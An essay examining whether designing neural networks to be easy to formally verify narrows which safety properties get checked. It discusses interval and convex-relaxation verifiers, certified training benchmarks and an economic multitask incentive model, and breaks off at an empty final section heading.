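# Does designing AI systems to be easy to verify narrow which safety properties get checked?

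## What a verifier proves and what it means to design for one

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a stated requirement, rather than testing it for failures. It began with hardware and ordinary programs and later extended to neural networks. Researchers who verify neural networks have held an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Proving something about a large system is usually infeasible unless its builders planned for proof. Some researchers therefore design for verification by choosing an architecture, a training method or a programming style to make proofs easier.

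Verification is attractive because a proof covers inputs that no tester will ever reach. But designing for it may lead people to check whatever is easy to prove and spend less effort on properties that matter more. Much of the argument depends on how verifiers work, especially why they so often fail to prove things that are true.

Testing can miss errors even in a small network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) looked for a slight change to a picture of a handwritten eight that would make an image classifier mislabel it. No pixel could change by more than 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They first used a standard attack, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, with 200 steps and ten random restarts. The classifier still labelled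 the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the classifier labelled as a two.

### Specifications, verifiers and local robustness

A specification states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough to use in a proof. For a neural network $f$, it usually consists of a condition $P$ on the input and a condition $Q$ on the output. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that $Q(f(x))$ holds for every $x$ that satisfies $P$. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, concerns networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A single bad input is enough to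 refute a specification. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example in which $f(x) = x$, the input may lie anywhere within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The input 0.99 violates this specification because the output is also 0.99.

A verifier can answer that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) classifies verifiers by soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one settles every case given enough time. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they answer "unknown" for many true properties. Designing a system for verification aims to let the verifier prove more of them.

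A verifier can be sound in theory and still have bugs in its code that make it unsound. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, which they trained so that the usual attacks would miss the counterexamples, and exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. Reliability still varies by tool. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool in the main track settled 3,164 problems and had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while another strong entrant settled 2,637 and had 94 such results.

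The property that researchers prove most often in image classification is local robustness: the answer stays the same for every input within a set distance, epsilon, of a given input. For a given input $x_0$ whose correct class is $y$, with $f_i(x)$ the network's score for class $i$, it reads

$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon: \quad f_y(x) > f_i(x) \ \text{ for every } i \ne y.$$

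The double bars stand for the largest change to any single coordinate, which in a picture is the largest change to any one pixel. An epsilon of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The property is local, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't show how the network will classify another photograph.

For that reason researchers report shares of a whole test set. Natural accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly as given. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the correct answer. The true robust share lies between the certified and adversarial figures, which can be far apart. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports a digit classifier, trained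 on attacked images, with an adversarial accuracy of 98.95% and a certified accuracy of about zero, since the verifier proved nothing for the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. That network is probably robust at most of its test images, but the verifier could not prove it. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network.

### Two networks that intervals treat differently

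Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to prove something about a network. It replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. Adding $[a, b]$ and $[c, d]$ gives $[a+c, b+d]$, and negating $[a, b]$ gives $[-b, -a]$. The common activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, applies to each endpoint separately.

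Mao and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy network, $y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where both inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$. The sum lies in $[-2, 2]$. Applying the ReLU gives $[0, 2]$, and subtracting that from 2 gives $[0, 2]$ again. These three steps prove that $y$ is nonnegative for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. The bounds are exact in this example because $y$ reaches both 0 and 2.

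The network $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ has two identical neurons whose outputs cancel, so its output is always 0. Each neuron lies in $[0, 2]$, and interval arithmetic computes $[0, 2]$ minus $[0, 2]$ as $[-2, 2]$. It does not track that the two neurons are always equal, so it has to allow for one being 2 while the other is 0. If the specification requires an output between −1 and 1, the network meets it easily, but the verifier still returns "unknown". Merging the duplicates into one neuron with outgoing weight $1 - 1 = 0$ tightens the bound to $[0, 0]$. The proof then succeeds, although the function, the specification and the verifier are unchanged. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, make the same point with the expression $x - x$, and with two networks that compute the same function but get interval bounds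 of $[0, 1.5]$ and $[0, 1]$.

A better verifier would help, up to a point. Complete verifiers generally use branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this method as repeatedly partitioning the problem into easier pieces. Cutting each input range of the cancelling network into four lets the plain interval method succeed on all 16 small boxes. With ten inputs instead of two, even cuts would require 20 pieces per input, or about ten trillion boxes. The best tools do much better by tracking linear relations between neurons and splitting on whether a ReLU is on or off, which settles the toy network in two cases. But the number of cases can double with every neuron whose state is uncertain, so these tools' performance also depends on how the network is built. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, makes properties harder to prove by rewriting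 a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more neurons that switch on and off within the allowed inputs.

This is why people design for verification. Gowal and colleagues trained a network to minimise both the ordinary error and a second error, computed from the worst class scores that the intervals allow. This favoured weights with tight bounds. On one digit task, using intervals alone then proved almost as much as using an exact solver.

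But tight bounds restrict the weights. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed that intervals are exact for a two-layer network without activation functions only when, for each input and output, all the routes between them through the hidden neurons have weights of the same sign. The cancelling network fails this condition because one route has weight +1 and the other −1. With $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, the designer can choose only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined weight matrix, or 19 out of 100 when $d$ is ten.

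In principle, provable networks need not be poor ones. Baader and colleagues proved that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed domain, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as one likes and has interval bounds as close to exact as one likes. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most activation functions in use. They also showed that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, there is no efficient general way to construct such a network, even starting from one that is already robust. So if training for provability makes a network worse at something else, the cause is the search or the network's size, and better methods might remove the problem.

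### Where people design for verification

Training networks for verifiers is the most developed case, and it can involve changing a network's architecture as well as its training objective. Some of the competition's networks were redesigned in this way. A database application, for example, used a tree of small networks with a switch that picked which one to run. Its proposers replaced the tree with a single larger network because the switch was inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle.

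Other researchers build models to be understood. They limit the number of connections, for example, or make the intermediate steps correspond to concepts a person can name, so that someone can trace how the model reached an answer. This more often produces an explanation than a proof, but it also limits how the system works so that people can say something reliable about it. Software engineers have the longest experience with this trade-off. To prove something about an operating system or a compiler, they give up convenient language features, keep the components small and leave out functions that would complicate the proof. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would extend this approach to much more capable systems, using a verifier to prove that an AI meets a safety specification relative to a model of the world.

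### Three senses of narrowing

People who say that designing for verification narrows safety work may mean that it changes which properties get examined, that it makes the system worse in some way, or that it misleads people who rely on the proof. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Selection is the claim that fewer kinds of properties get examined because verifiers can prove only some. The competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, offers a small example. Cordeiro and colleagues complained that it could refer to only one network at a time, which ruled out directly asking whether two networks agree. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear constraints. Four benchmarks in that year's competition, with 200 of the 3,618 problems, exist only in the new version. That looks like selection easing once the tools could express more, although the proposers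 may just have wanted to try out a new format. It was also possible to work around some of the old limits. A power-grid benchmark was meant to check trigonometric constraints that the language couldn't state, so its proposers built the formulas into the network.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) justifies its form of specification as "sufficiently expressive for commonly-used properties", and gives local robustness as the example. This is a sensible choice for a paper about algorithms. But if everyone makes it, the properties in common use determine what the tools can express, which in turn helps keep those properties in common use.

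A count of proofs can't establish that verification has narrowed which properties get checked. Suppose nine proofs in ten concern local robustness. If the same people would otherwise have tested a wider range of properties, verification has narrowed their work. If they would have tested only a handful of inputs, or if colleagues test everything else anyway, it has added to what gets checked. What people would have checked otherwise is the hardest thing to observe. A good study would follow similar teams with and without verifiers, or one team before and after it adopted them, and would record total effort, since proofs may take time from other checks.

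A side effect occurs when optimising a system for a provable property makes it worse on an unproved one. Mao and colleagues tested digit classifiers on images with 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from training. Networks trained for provable robustness did worse than a normally trained one when the brightness was changed, but better on many of the other corruptions. An experimenter can test for side effects by training two networks on the same data with the same architecture and changing only the training method, but must tune both with equal care. When the same researchers tuned older methods properly, the advantage of the newest ones over plain interval training on one digit task shrank from about 8% fewer certified errors to about 2.5%. A poorly tuned baseline could also make a side effect appear where there is none, or hide a real one.

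People overread a proof when they take it to cover more than its specification says. Verifiers generally work on a converted copy of a network and treat its numbers as exact, whereas the deployed network rounds them. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most publications in the field rely on the unstated assumption that the guarantee carries over, and they cite work that found inputs on which the rounded network breaks a property certified for the exact one. This gap makes overreading possible, but showing that it happens requires evidence of what people believed or decided after they saw the certificate. It also requires a comparison with what they would have concluded from a good test score, since people overread those too. Overreading can also lead to selection, because a team that takes a proof of local robustness for a proof of safety may cancel the tests it had planned for other properties.

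## Why an easily proved property might crowd out others, and when it would not

An easily proved property would crowd out others only if something led people who can prove it to spend less time on the rest. Economists have studied a similar problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, as some reformers wanted. Critics, who preferred a fixed wage, answered that teachers paid this way would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. If safety researchers respond to rewards as the critics expected teachers to, they could likewise concentrate on a provable property and neglect others.

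### The multitask model

In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only noisy measures of the results and pays a wage that rises in proportion to them. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all, and the worker does some of task 2 without extra pay. The best reward per unit of task 1 is then

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

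Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. $C_{12}$ is how much an extra unit of effort on task 1 raises the worker's cost of a further unit on task 2, and $C_{22}$ is how much an extra unit on task 2 raises that same cost. The fraction $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the effort on task 2 that the worker drops for each extra unit on task 1. So the reward should equal the value of extra effort on task 1 minus the value of the task 2 effort it displaces. If extra effort is worth twice as much on task 2 as on task 1, and each extra hour on task 1 displaces half an hour on task 2, the right reward is zero, even though task 1 is measured perfectly. If work on task 1 makes task 2 easier, the fraction is negative and the employer should pay more than $B_1$.

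Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which a contractor renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects those entirely. The contractor finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead the contractor to put all their effort into meeting the deadline, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price.

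Safety researchers are not paid per theorem, but publications and prizes depend on results that other people can compare, and a certified accuracy or a number of solved competition problems is easy to compare. A weak form of the model's reward is therefore plausible. The employer in the model knows what both tasks are worth and sets the reward accordingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model largely to explain why employers so seldom pay by results. In fast food, for example, franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically get no incentive pay. No single employer sets the rewards for a research field. Reviewers, funders and competition organisers each set their own, and none of them is responsible for how the total effort is divided. In this respect, crowding out looks more likely in a research field than in a well-run firm.

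The assumption that nobody can measure the other task fits less well, because a property that no verifier can prove may still be measurable. A team can measure adversarial accuracy without a proof, and it can count the failures its testers find. The model also allows rewards based on a noisy measure, though smaller ones. Proof is also not the only thing that could distort effort this way, since a field that rewarded only benchmark scores would neglect other tasks.

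The model also assumes that the tasks compete for the same effort. That is realistic for a doctoral student or a small team, but less so for a whole field, because someone trained in program verification might otherwise have verified compilers instead of looking for failures in AI systems. The tasks may even help each other, since writing a specification makes a team decide what the system must do, which gives its testers something to test. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that one limit of their model, in the version where all effort is interchangeable, is that it excludes such complementary tasks.

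As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with weaker ones, even if the two workers start out identical. A laboratory could do this with a verification group and a separate testing group. That might prevent selection, but it would do less about side effects, because both groups work on the same network. If the verification group chooses a training method that makes proofs easier, the testers have to accept whatever else that method does to the system. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that an employer can't always separate tasks, and give the example of quality and output on a production line.

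### An illustration with ten units of effort

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from data. A team has ten units of effort. It spends $x$ of them on a provable property A and the rest on an unprovable property B, and the harm it avoids is

$$H(x) = \sqrt{x} + 2\sqrt{10 - x}.$$

Because of the square roots, the first units of effort on each property do the most good, and the 2 makes B more important. The best split puts 2 units on A and 8 on B, where one more unit would do equal good on either, and $H$ is about 7.07. If the team is rewarded only for A and cares about nothing else, it spends all ten units there and $H$ falls to about 3.16. A milder distortion may be more realistic, in which the team still cares about B but its rewards double the weight it gives to A. The team then puts 5 units on each, and $H$ is about 6.71.

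If there is instead no distortion, but proof tools make work on A four times as productive, the first term becomes $\sqrt{4x}$, the best split is again 5 and 5, and $H$ is about 8.94. B loses three of its eight units, so the harm avoided on B falls from 5.66 to 4.47, but the harm avoided on A rises by more.

In both cases the team's time shifted from 2 and 8 to 5 and 5, but safety got worse in one and improved in the other. Evidence that researchers have shifted towards provable properties therefore can't show by itself that the shift did harm. Better tools also don't fix the problem of bad rewards. A team with the improved tools that works only on A reaches about 6.32, less than the balanced team reached with the old ones.

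Making A easier to prove doesn't always draw more effort to it. The effect depends on how quickly the returns from work on A diminish. If the benefits grew with the logarithm of the work done, a fourfold improvement would add the same amount however the team split its effort, so the team would have no reason to change the split. Easier proof can even shift effort to B, the unprovable property, if A is a task the team can finish. Suppose two units of work complete A and further work adds nothing. Tools that cut the work needed to half a unit leave 9.5 units for B instead of 8, and $H$ rises from 7.07 to about 7.58.

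Some verification work can be finished. A team can settle every property on a list for a collision-avoidance network of fixed size, at least until someone retrains the network. Certified accuracy on images is much more open-ended, since researchers can always try a larger epsilon, a larger network or a harder dataset. So as proofs get easier, a researcher improving certified accuracy has more reason to keep working on it than an engineer with a finite list.

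Much of the disagreement is about how much B matters relative to A. The formula assumes B matters twice as much, but nobody knows the true figure. If B mattered half as much as A, the best split would be 8 for A and 2 for B. So two people could agree on how a team spends its time and still disagree about whether it neglects B.

Similar worries come up elsewhere in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and note that most evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research use verifiable ones. But they call a task verifiable if someone can easily check whether it succeeded, whereas a proof covers every allowed input. The gap they describe is also in what AI does well, which is separate from what people choose to check. A closer parallel is perplexity, which measures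 how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a shared metric for safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan said that GPT-4.5 has better perplexity than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's index of overall ability (137 against 149), so a limit on perplexity would stop the weaker model first. Kaplan also argued that developers could easily worsen a model's perplexity without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. That last objection is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument.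 Proof is much harder to game because a developer can't get a false certificate from a sound verifier, but the developer may still choose a weak specification.

### What the hardness results imply

The illustration assumed that A is provable and B is not. Complexity theory explains part of the difference between properties, though less than one might expect. A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known method solves every case of them quickly. In verification, the solution is a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) credits Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their verifier, Reluplex, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful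 change to one input of a network with 300 neurons. Today's tools are much faster, but they can still be slow in the worst case.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a neural network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution is a choice of values that satisfies every clause. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) gives the expressions needed. With 1 for true and 0 for false, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 if at least one of a clause's three terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, and the specification requires the total to stay below the number of clauses, so a counterexample is a solution to the puzzle. A second expression, $\epsilon - x + \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, is negative unless $x$ lies within a small $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1, which rules out inputs in between. A verifier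 that handled every network quickly could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

Simplifying the architecture doesn't make verification much easier in the worst case. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with only two layers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that removing the ReLUs altogether reduces the problem to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently, but the network can then compute only linear functions. However, a designer only needs their own network to be easy to verify. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* reports that exact verification was fast for networks from one kind of certified training and much slower for normally trained ones. Another group trained networks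 to speed up an exact verifier, but this made the networks perform worse.

These results don't show that local robustness is easier to verify than other properties. Finding an input on which two networks choose different classes is also NP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification* shows that deciding whether a network can produce every possible output is NP-hard, and conjectures that the problem is even harder with two or more outputs. Local robustness is easier in practice because it concerns a small region. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that after guessing which ReLUs are on and which are off, a verifier only has to solve a linear program. In a small enough box, most ReLUs never switch. If ten are uncertain, there are at most 1,024 combinations to check. A property of the whole input space might leave 300 uncertain, which gives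 about $10^{90}$ combinations. Even with good verifiers, this clearly favours properties that concern small regions.

Some properties also go unchecked because nobody has managed to specify them, not because they are hard to prove. For example, a verifier can't check "the assistant is honest" because nobody has a $P$ and $Q$ to give it. Even for pictures, it is hard to define a distance that matches what people would call a small change. A faster verifier wouldn't bring such properties back into consideration, although it might free some people to work on specifying them.

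### What convex relaxations can certify

Most practical verifiers use convex relaxations to avoid checking every combination. They replace the bent graph of a ReLU with a shape that contains it and has no dents or holes. For an input $z$ between −1 and 1, the smallest such shape around a single ReLU is a triangle, in which the output $r$ satisfies $r \ge 0$, $r \ge z$ and $r \le (z+1)/2$.

This loses information even on very simple functions. The larger of two numbers is $\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y)$. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so does the larger one, but the triangle only gives the upper bound $(x + y + 1)/2$, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computing this function gets exact bounds from the triangle on every box of inputs. Yet a person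 can easily find the exact upper bound by evaluating the function where both inputs are largest, because it never decreases when either input grows. A property can therefore be obvious to a person but out of reach of the standard tools, and a team that checks only the properties its verifier can prove would miss it.

Intervals have stricter limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, place three points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify everything correctly up to the midpoints, but intervals can't prove this for a ReLU network of any shape. For networks with only one hidden layer, intervals also can't prove robustness around nine or more such points at a radius of 0.5. Mirman and colleagues say this helps to explain why provably robust networks are so much less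 accurate than ordinary ones. The result for networks of any shape seems weak support for that, because it requires regions that touch. The approximation theorem in the 2019 work by Baader and colleagues implies that deeper networks can have interval proofs for any radius short of the midpoint. Photographs of different things are probably much further apart than the changes researchers allow.

Treating many neurons together helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first layers turn a square of inputs into a triangle with two spikes, with tips at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is never below 1 on that shape. Any convex shape that contains both tips also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1),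 where the expression is 0. So a layer-by-layer convex relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it handles together, and for other networks the error can be arbitrarily large.

The same work contains some of the most encouraging theoretical results for design for verification. A designer can make a multi-neuron relaxation exact by adding a polynomial number of carefully chosen neurons to a network, without changing the function it computes. Dividing the inputs into suitable pieces also makes the relaxation exact. Rewriting the network in this way can't have side effects on its behaviour, because every output stays the same. Certified training, by contrast, looks for a different function that suits the verifier, so the limits of relaxations could do harm there. Those limits restrict which networks a team can certify more directly than which properties it chooses to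 examine, so they are a better argument that design for verification has side effects than that it narrows which properties get checked.

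## Experiments on training networks so that robustness can be proved

Researchers can measure the side effects of design for verification by training similar networks with and without a verifier in mind. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues were among the first to do this, in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), and called the idea co-design. People usually trained a network first and tried to verify it afterwards, which often took too long to be practical. Some groups had already trained networks to suit one relaxation, but their proof methods worked much less well on networks trained for a different one. Xiao and colleagues instead looked for features that would make a network easier for any exact verifier to check.

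### Fewer cases to check

The main obstacle for an exact verifier is unstable ReLUs, meaning those that might be on for some allowed inputs and off for others. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, will therefore probably be easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. Having fewer nonzero weights also makes a network easier to verify, because the verifier has a smaller system of equations to solve.

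Xiao and colleagues first tried reducing the number of connections in a network. They trained one network on attacked images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.1. They trained a second in the same way but added a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives many of them towards zero, and then deleted every weight smaller than 0.001. The verifier proved robustness for 19% of images on the ordinary network, with a limit of an hour per image. For the sparse network, the proportion rose to 89.13%, even with a limit of two minutes. Natural accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%. The 19% is approximate because it comes from 100 images rather than the full test set of 10,000, but the difference is far too large to be explained by sampling.

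They then trained the ReLUs to be stable. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the number that enters each ReLU. If both bounds have the same sign, the ReLU can't switch and the product $u \cdot l$ is positive. For every ReLU, Xiao and colleagues added this term to the error that training minimises:

$$-\tanh(1 + u \cdot l)$$

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Bounds of −2 and 2 give a penalty of about 0.995, bounds of −1 and 1 give 0, and bounds of 1 and 3 give about −0.999. Training therefore pushes each ReLU's whole range to one side of zero. Counting the unstable ReLUs would be more direct, but a count changes in jumps, so training would have no slope to follow.

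On MNIST, this made verification another 4 to 13 times faster and lowered natural accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty made it 65 times faster and lowered accuracy by one point. At an epsilon of 0.1, the share of images proved robust rose from 91.58% to 94.33%.

Stability training reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an epsilon of 8/255, it nearly tripled the share of images proved robust, from 7.09% to 20.27%. But natural accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. So the network probably became less robust even though its provable robustness improved. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to faster verification, which allowed the verifier to finish far more proofs within two minutes.

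Their larger MNIST network shows how this could mislead a developer. At an epsilon of 0.3, it withstood the attack on 93.25% of images, compared with 92.05% for the small network. But the verifier proved robustness for only 59.60% of the images it tried on the large network, compared with 80.68% on the small one. A developer who ranked the two by proofs would choose the small network, although the attack results suggest it is slightly less robust.

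A later method achieves stability without computing bounds during training. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that searches near each training image for the input that changes the neurons' behaviour most, and penalises the change. An MNIST network with about 1.9 million parameters was trained this way and verified at an epsilon of 0.2, with two minutes allowed per image. The verifier proved 46.3% of the properties, against 2.3% for the best of three rival methods, one of which was the stability training of Xiao and colleagues. Natural accuracy was 99.0%, against 99.1% to 99.3% for the rivals, and accuracy under attack was about the same. At an epsilon of 0.3, the verifier proved no properties for any of the four networks. Combining the new method with others sometimes reduced accuracy. On one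 smaller network, adding it to ordinary adversarial training cut natural accuracy by 5.7 points and accuracy under attack, at an epsilon of 0.3, by 21.6 points.

### The main training methods

Most later work puts the proof method itself into the training objective. Ideally, training would minimise the worst error that any allowed change to an image can cause, but computing that error exactly takes far too long. It does lie between two quantities that are cheap to compute:

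$$L_{\text{attack}} \le L_{\text{worst}} \le L_{\text{interval}}.$$

Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst image found by a step-by-step attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), while plain interval bound propagation (IBP) training minimises the worst error that IBP's bounds allow.

SABR runs an attack to find a bad image, draws a box around it that is much smaller than the full allowed region, and passes intervals through that box alone. This penalises the network less for loose bounds, because intervals grow less from a small box. TAPS divides the network in two. It passes intervals through the first part and then attacks the second part, looking for the worst point within the resulting box. The intervals overestimate the error and the attack underestimates it, so the two mistakes partly cancel. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average:

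$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \tau\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

With an attack error of 0.5, an interval error of 3 and a weight $\tau$ of 0.1, for example, the result is 0.75.

None of these three methods minimises a true upper bound on the worst error. This doesn't weaken the final proof, because a sound verifier checks the finished network over the whole allowed region.

Relaxations tighter than intervals can prove more about a finished network, but training with them often lowers certified accuracy. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) traces this to two other properties of relaxations: continuity, since a tight bound may jump when the weights change slightly, and sensitivity, or how sharply the bound changes with the weights. Modifying the relaxations to improve one property often made another worse. Tighter relaxations do sometimes help in training.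 In the CTBENCH benchmark, CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter relaxation for the final layer, certified 57.11% of CIFAR-10 images at an epsilon of 2/255, against 55.99% for plain intervals. At 8/255 it certified 32.59%, against 35.28% for intervals.

### What the networks gained and lost

CTBENCH gives the fairest large comparison, because Mao and colleagues trained every method on the same seven-layer architecture and tuned each one systematically. The table shows the percentages for natural, adversarial and certified accuracy, in that order. TinyImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

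| Images and epsilon | PGD | IBP | SABR | TAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 / ≈0 | 98.87 / 98.27 / 98.26 | 99.08 / 98.47 / 98.40 | 99.16 / 98.58 / 98.52 | 99.18 / 98.44 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 / ≈0 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 | 98.66 / 94.46 / 93.68 | 98.56 / 94.66 / 93.95 | 98.74 / 94.55 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈0 | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 77.86 / 65.56 / 63.61 | 74.44 / 62.62 / 61.27 | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 |
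| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈0 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 52.71 / 36.11 / 35.34 | 49.96 / 35.69 / 35.25 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 / ≈0 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 | 30.58 / 21.16 / 20.96 | 28.64 / 21.71 / 21.58 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

On MNIST, training for provability barely reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's natural accuracy is about 10 points lower than that of the adversarially trained (PGD) network, and its adversarial accuracy is about 5 points lower. However, the share of inputs on which the MTL-IBP network is robust is known to lie between 64.41% and 67.69%, whereas for the PGD network it could be anything up to 72.41%. Someone who trusts the attack would prefer the PGD network on both measures. The MTL-IBP network is the safer choice only if attacks overstate the PGD network's robustness by several points.

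At 8/255 the networks are about equally robust under attack, but the IBP network misclassifies 3,020 more of the 10,000 unaltered test pictures than the PGD network does. The IBP network's robustness is proved for 3,528 pictures. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often someone will attack the system.

Some of the accuracy is lost by making the network robust, rather than by making its robustness provable. A normally trained network classifies 91.27% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. At an epsilon of 2/255, adversarial training lowers that by 2.6 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 9.9. At 8/255, the drops are 12.6 points and a further 24.4. Comparing a certified network with a normal one would therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost to provability, especially at the larger epsilon.

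Each zero in the certified column is a rough estimate because it rests on only ten images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) checked 500 images for similar networks. On CIFAR-10, the verifier proved robustness for 1.2% of the images at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but on TinyImageNet it did so for 17.4%. If the true share were 17.4%, ten random images would all fail about 15% of the time. Adversarial training with a penalty on large weights, which De Palma used, can evidently produce some provable robustness by itself.

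Mao and colleagues also found that certified networks tend to fail on the same images. They trained six networks by different methods on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3. Of the 10,000 test images, 452 had no proof for any network and 9,180 had one for all six. If the failures had been independent, nearly every image would have had a proof for at least one network, but only 6,816 would have had one for all six. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder. Because the failures overlap, running several certified networks together would leave more images without a proof than one would expect from their individual scores.

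The results on corrupted images again help separate the effects of provability from those of robustness. Certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges, and worse on images with a stripe across them. But adversarial training usually didn't help either with the corruptions that hurt certified networks, such as changes in brightness. So the damage more likely comes from training for robustness to small pixel changes than from making that robustness provable. Higher certified accuracy also didn't reliably go with better performance on the corrupted images.

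### Does provability make networks less robust?

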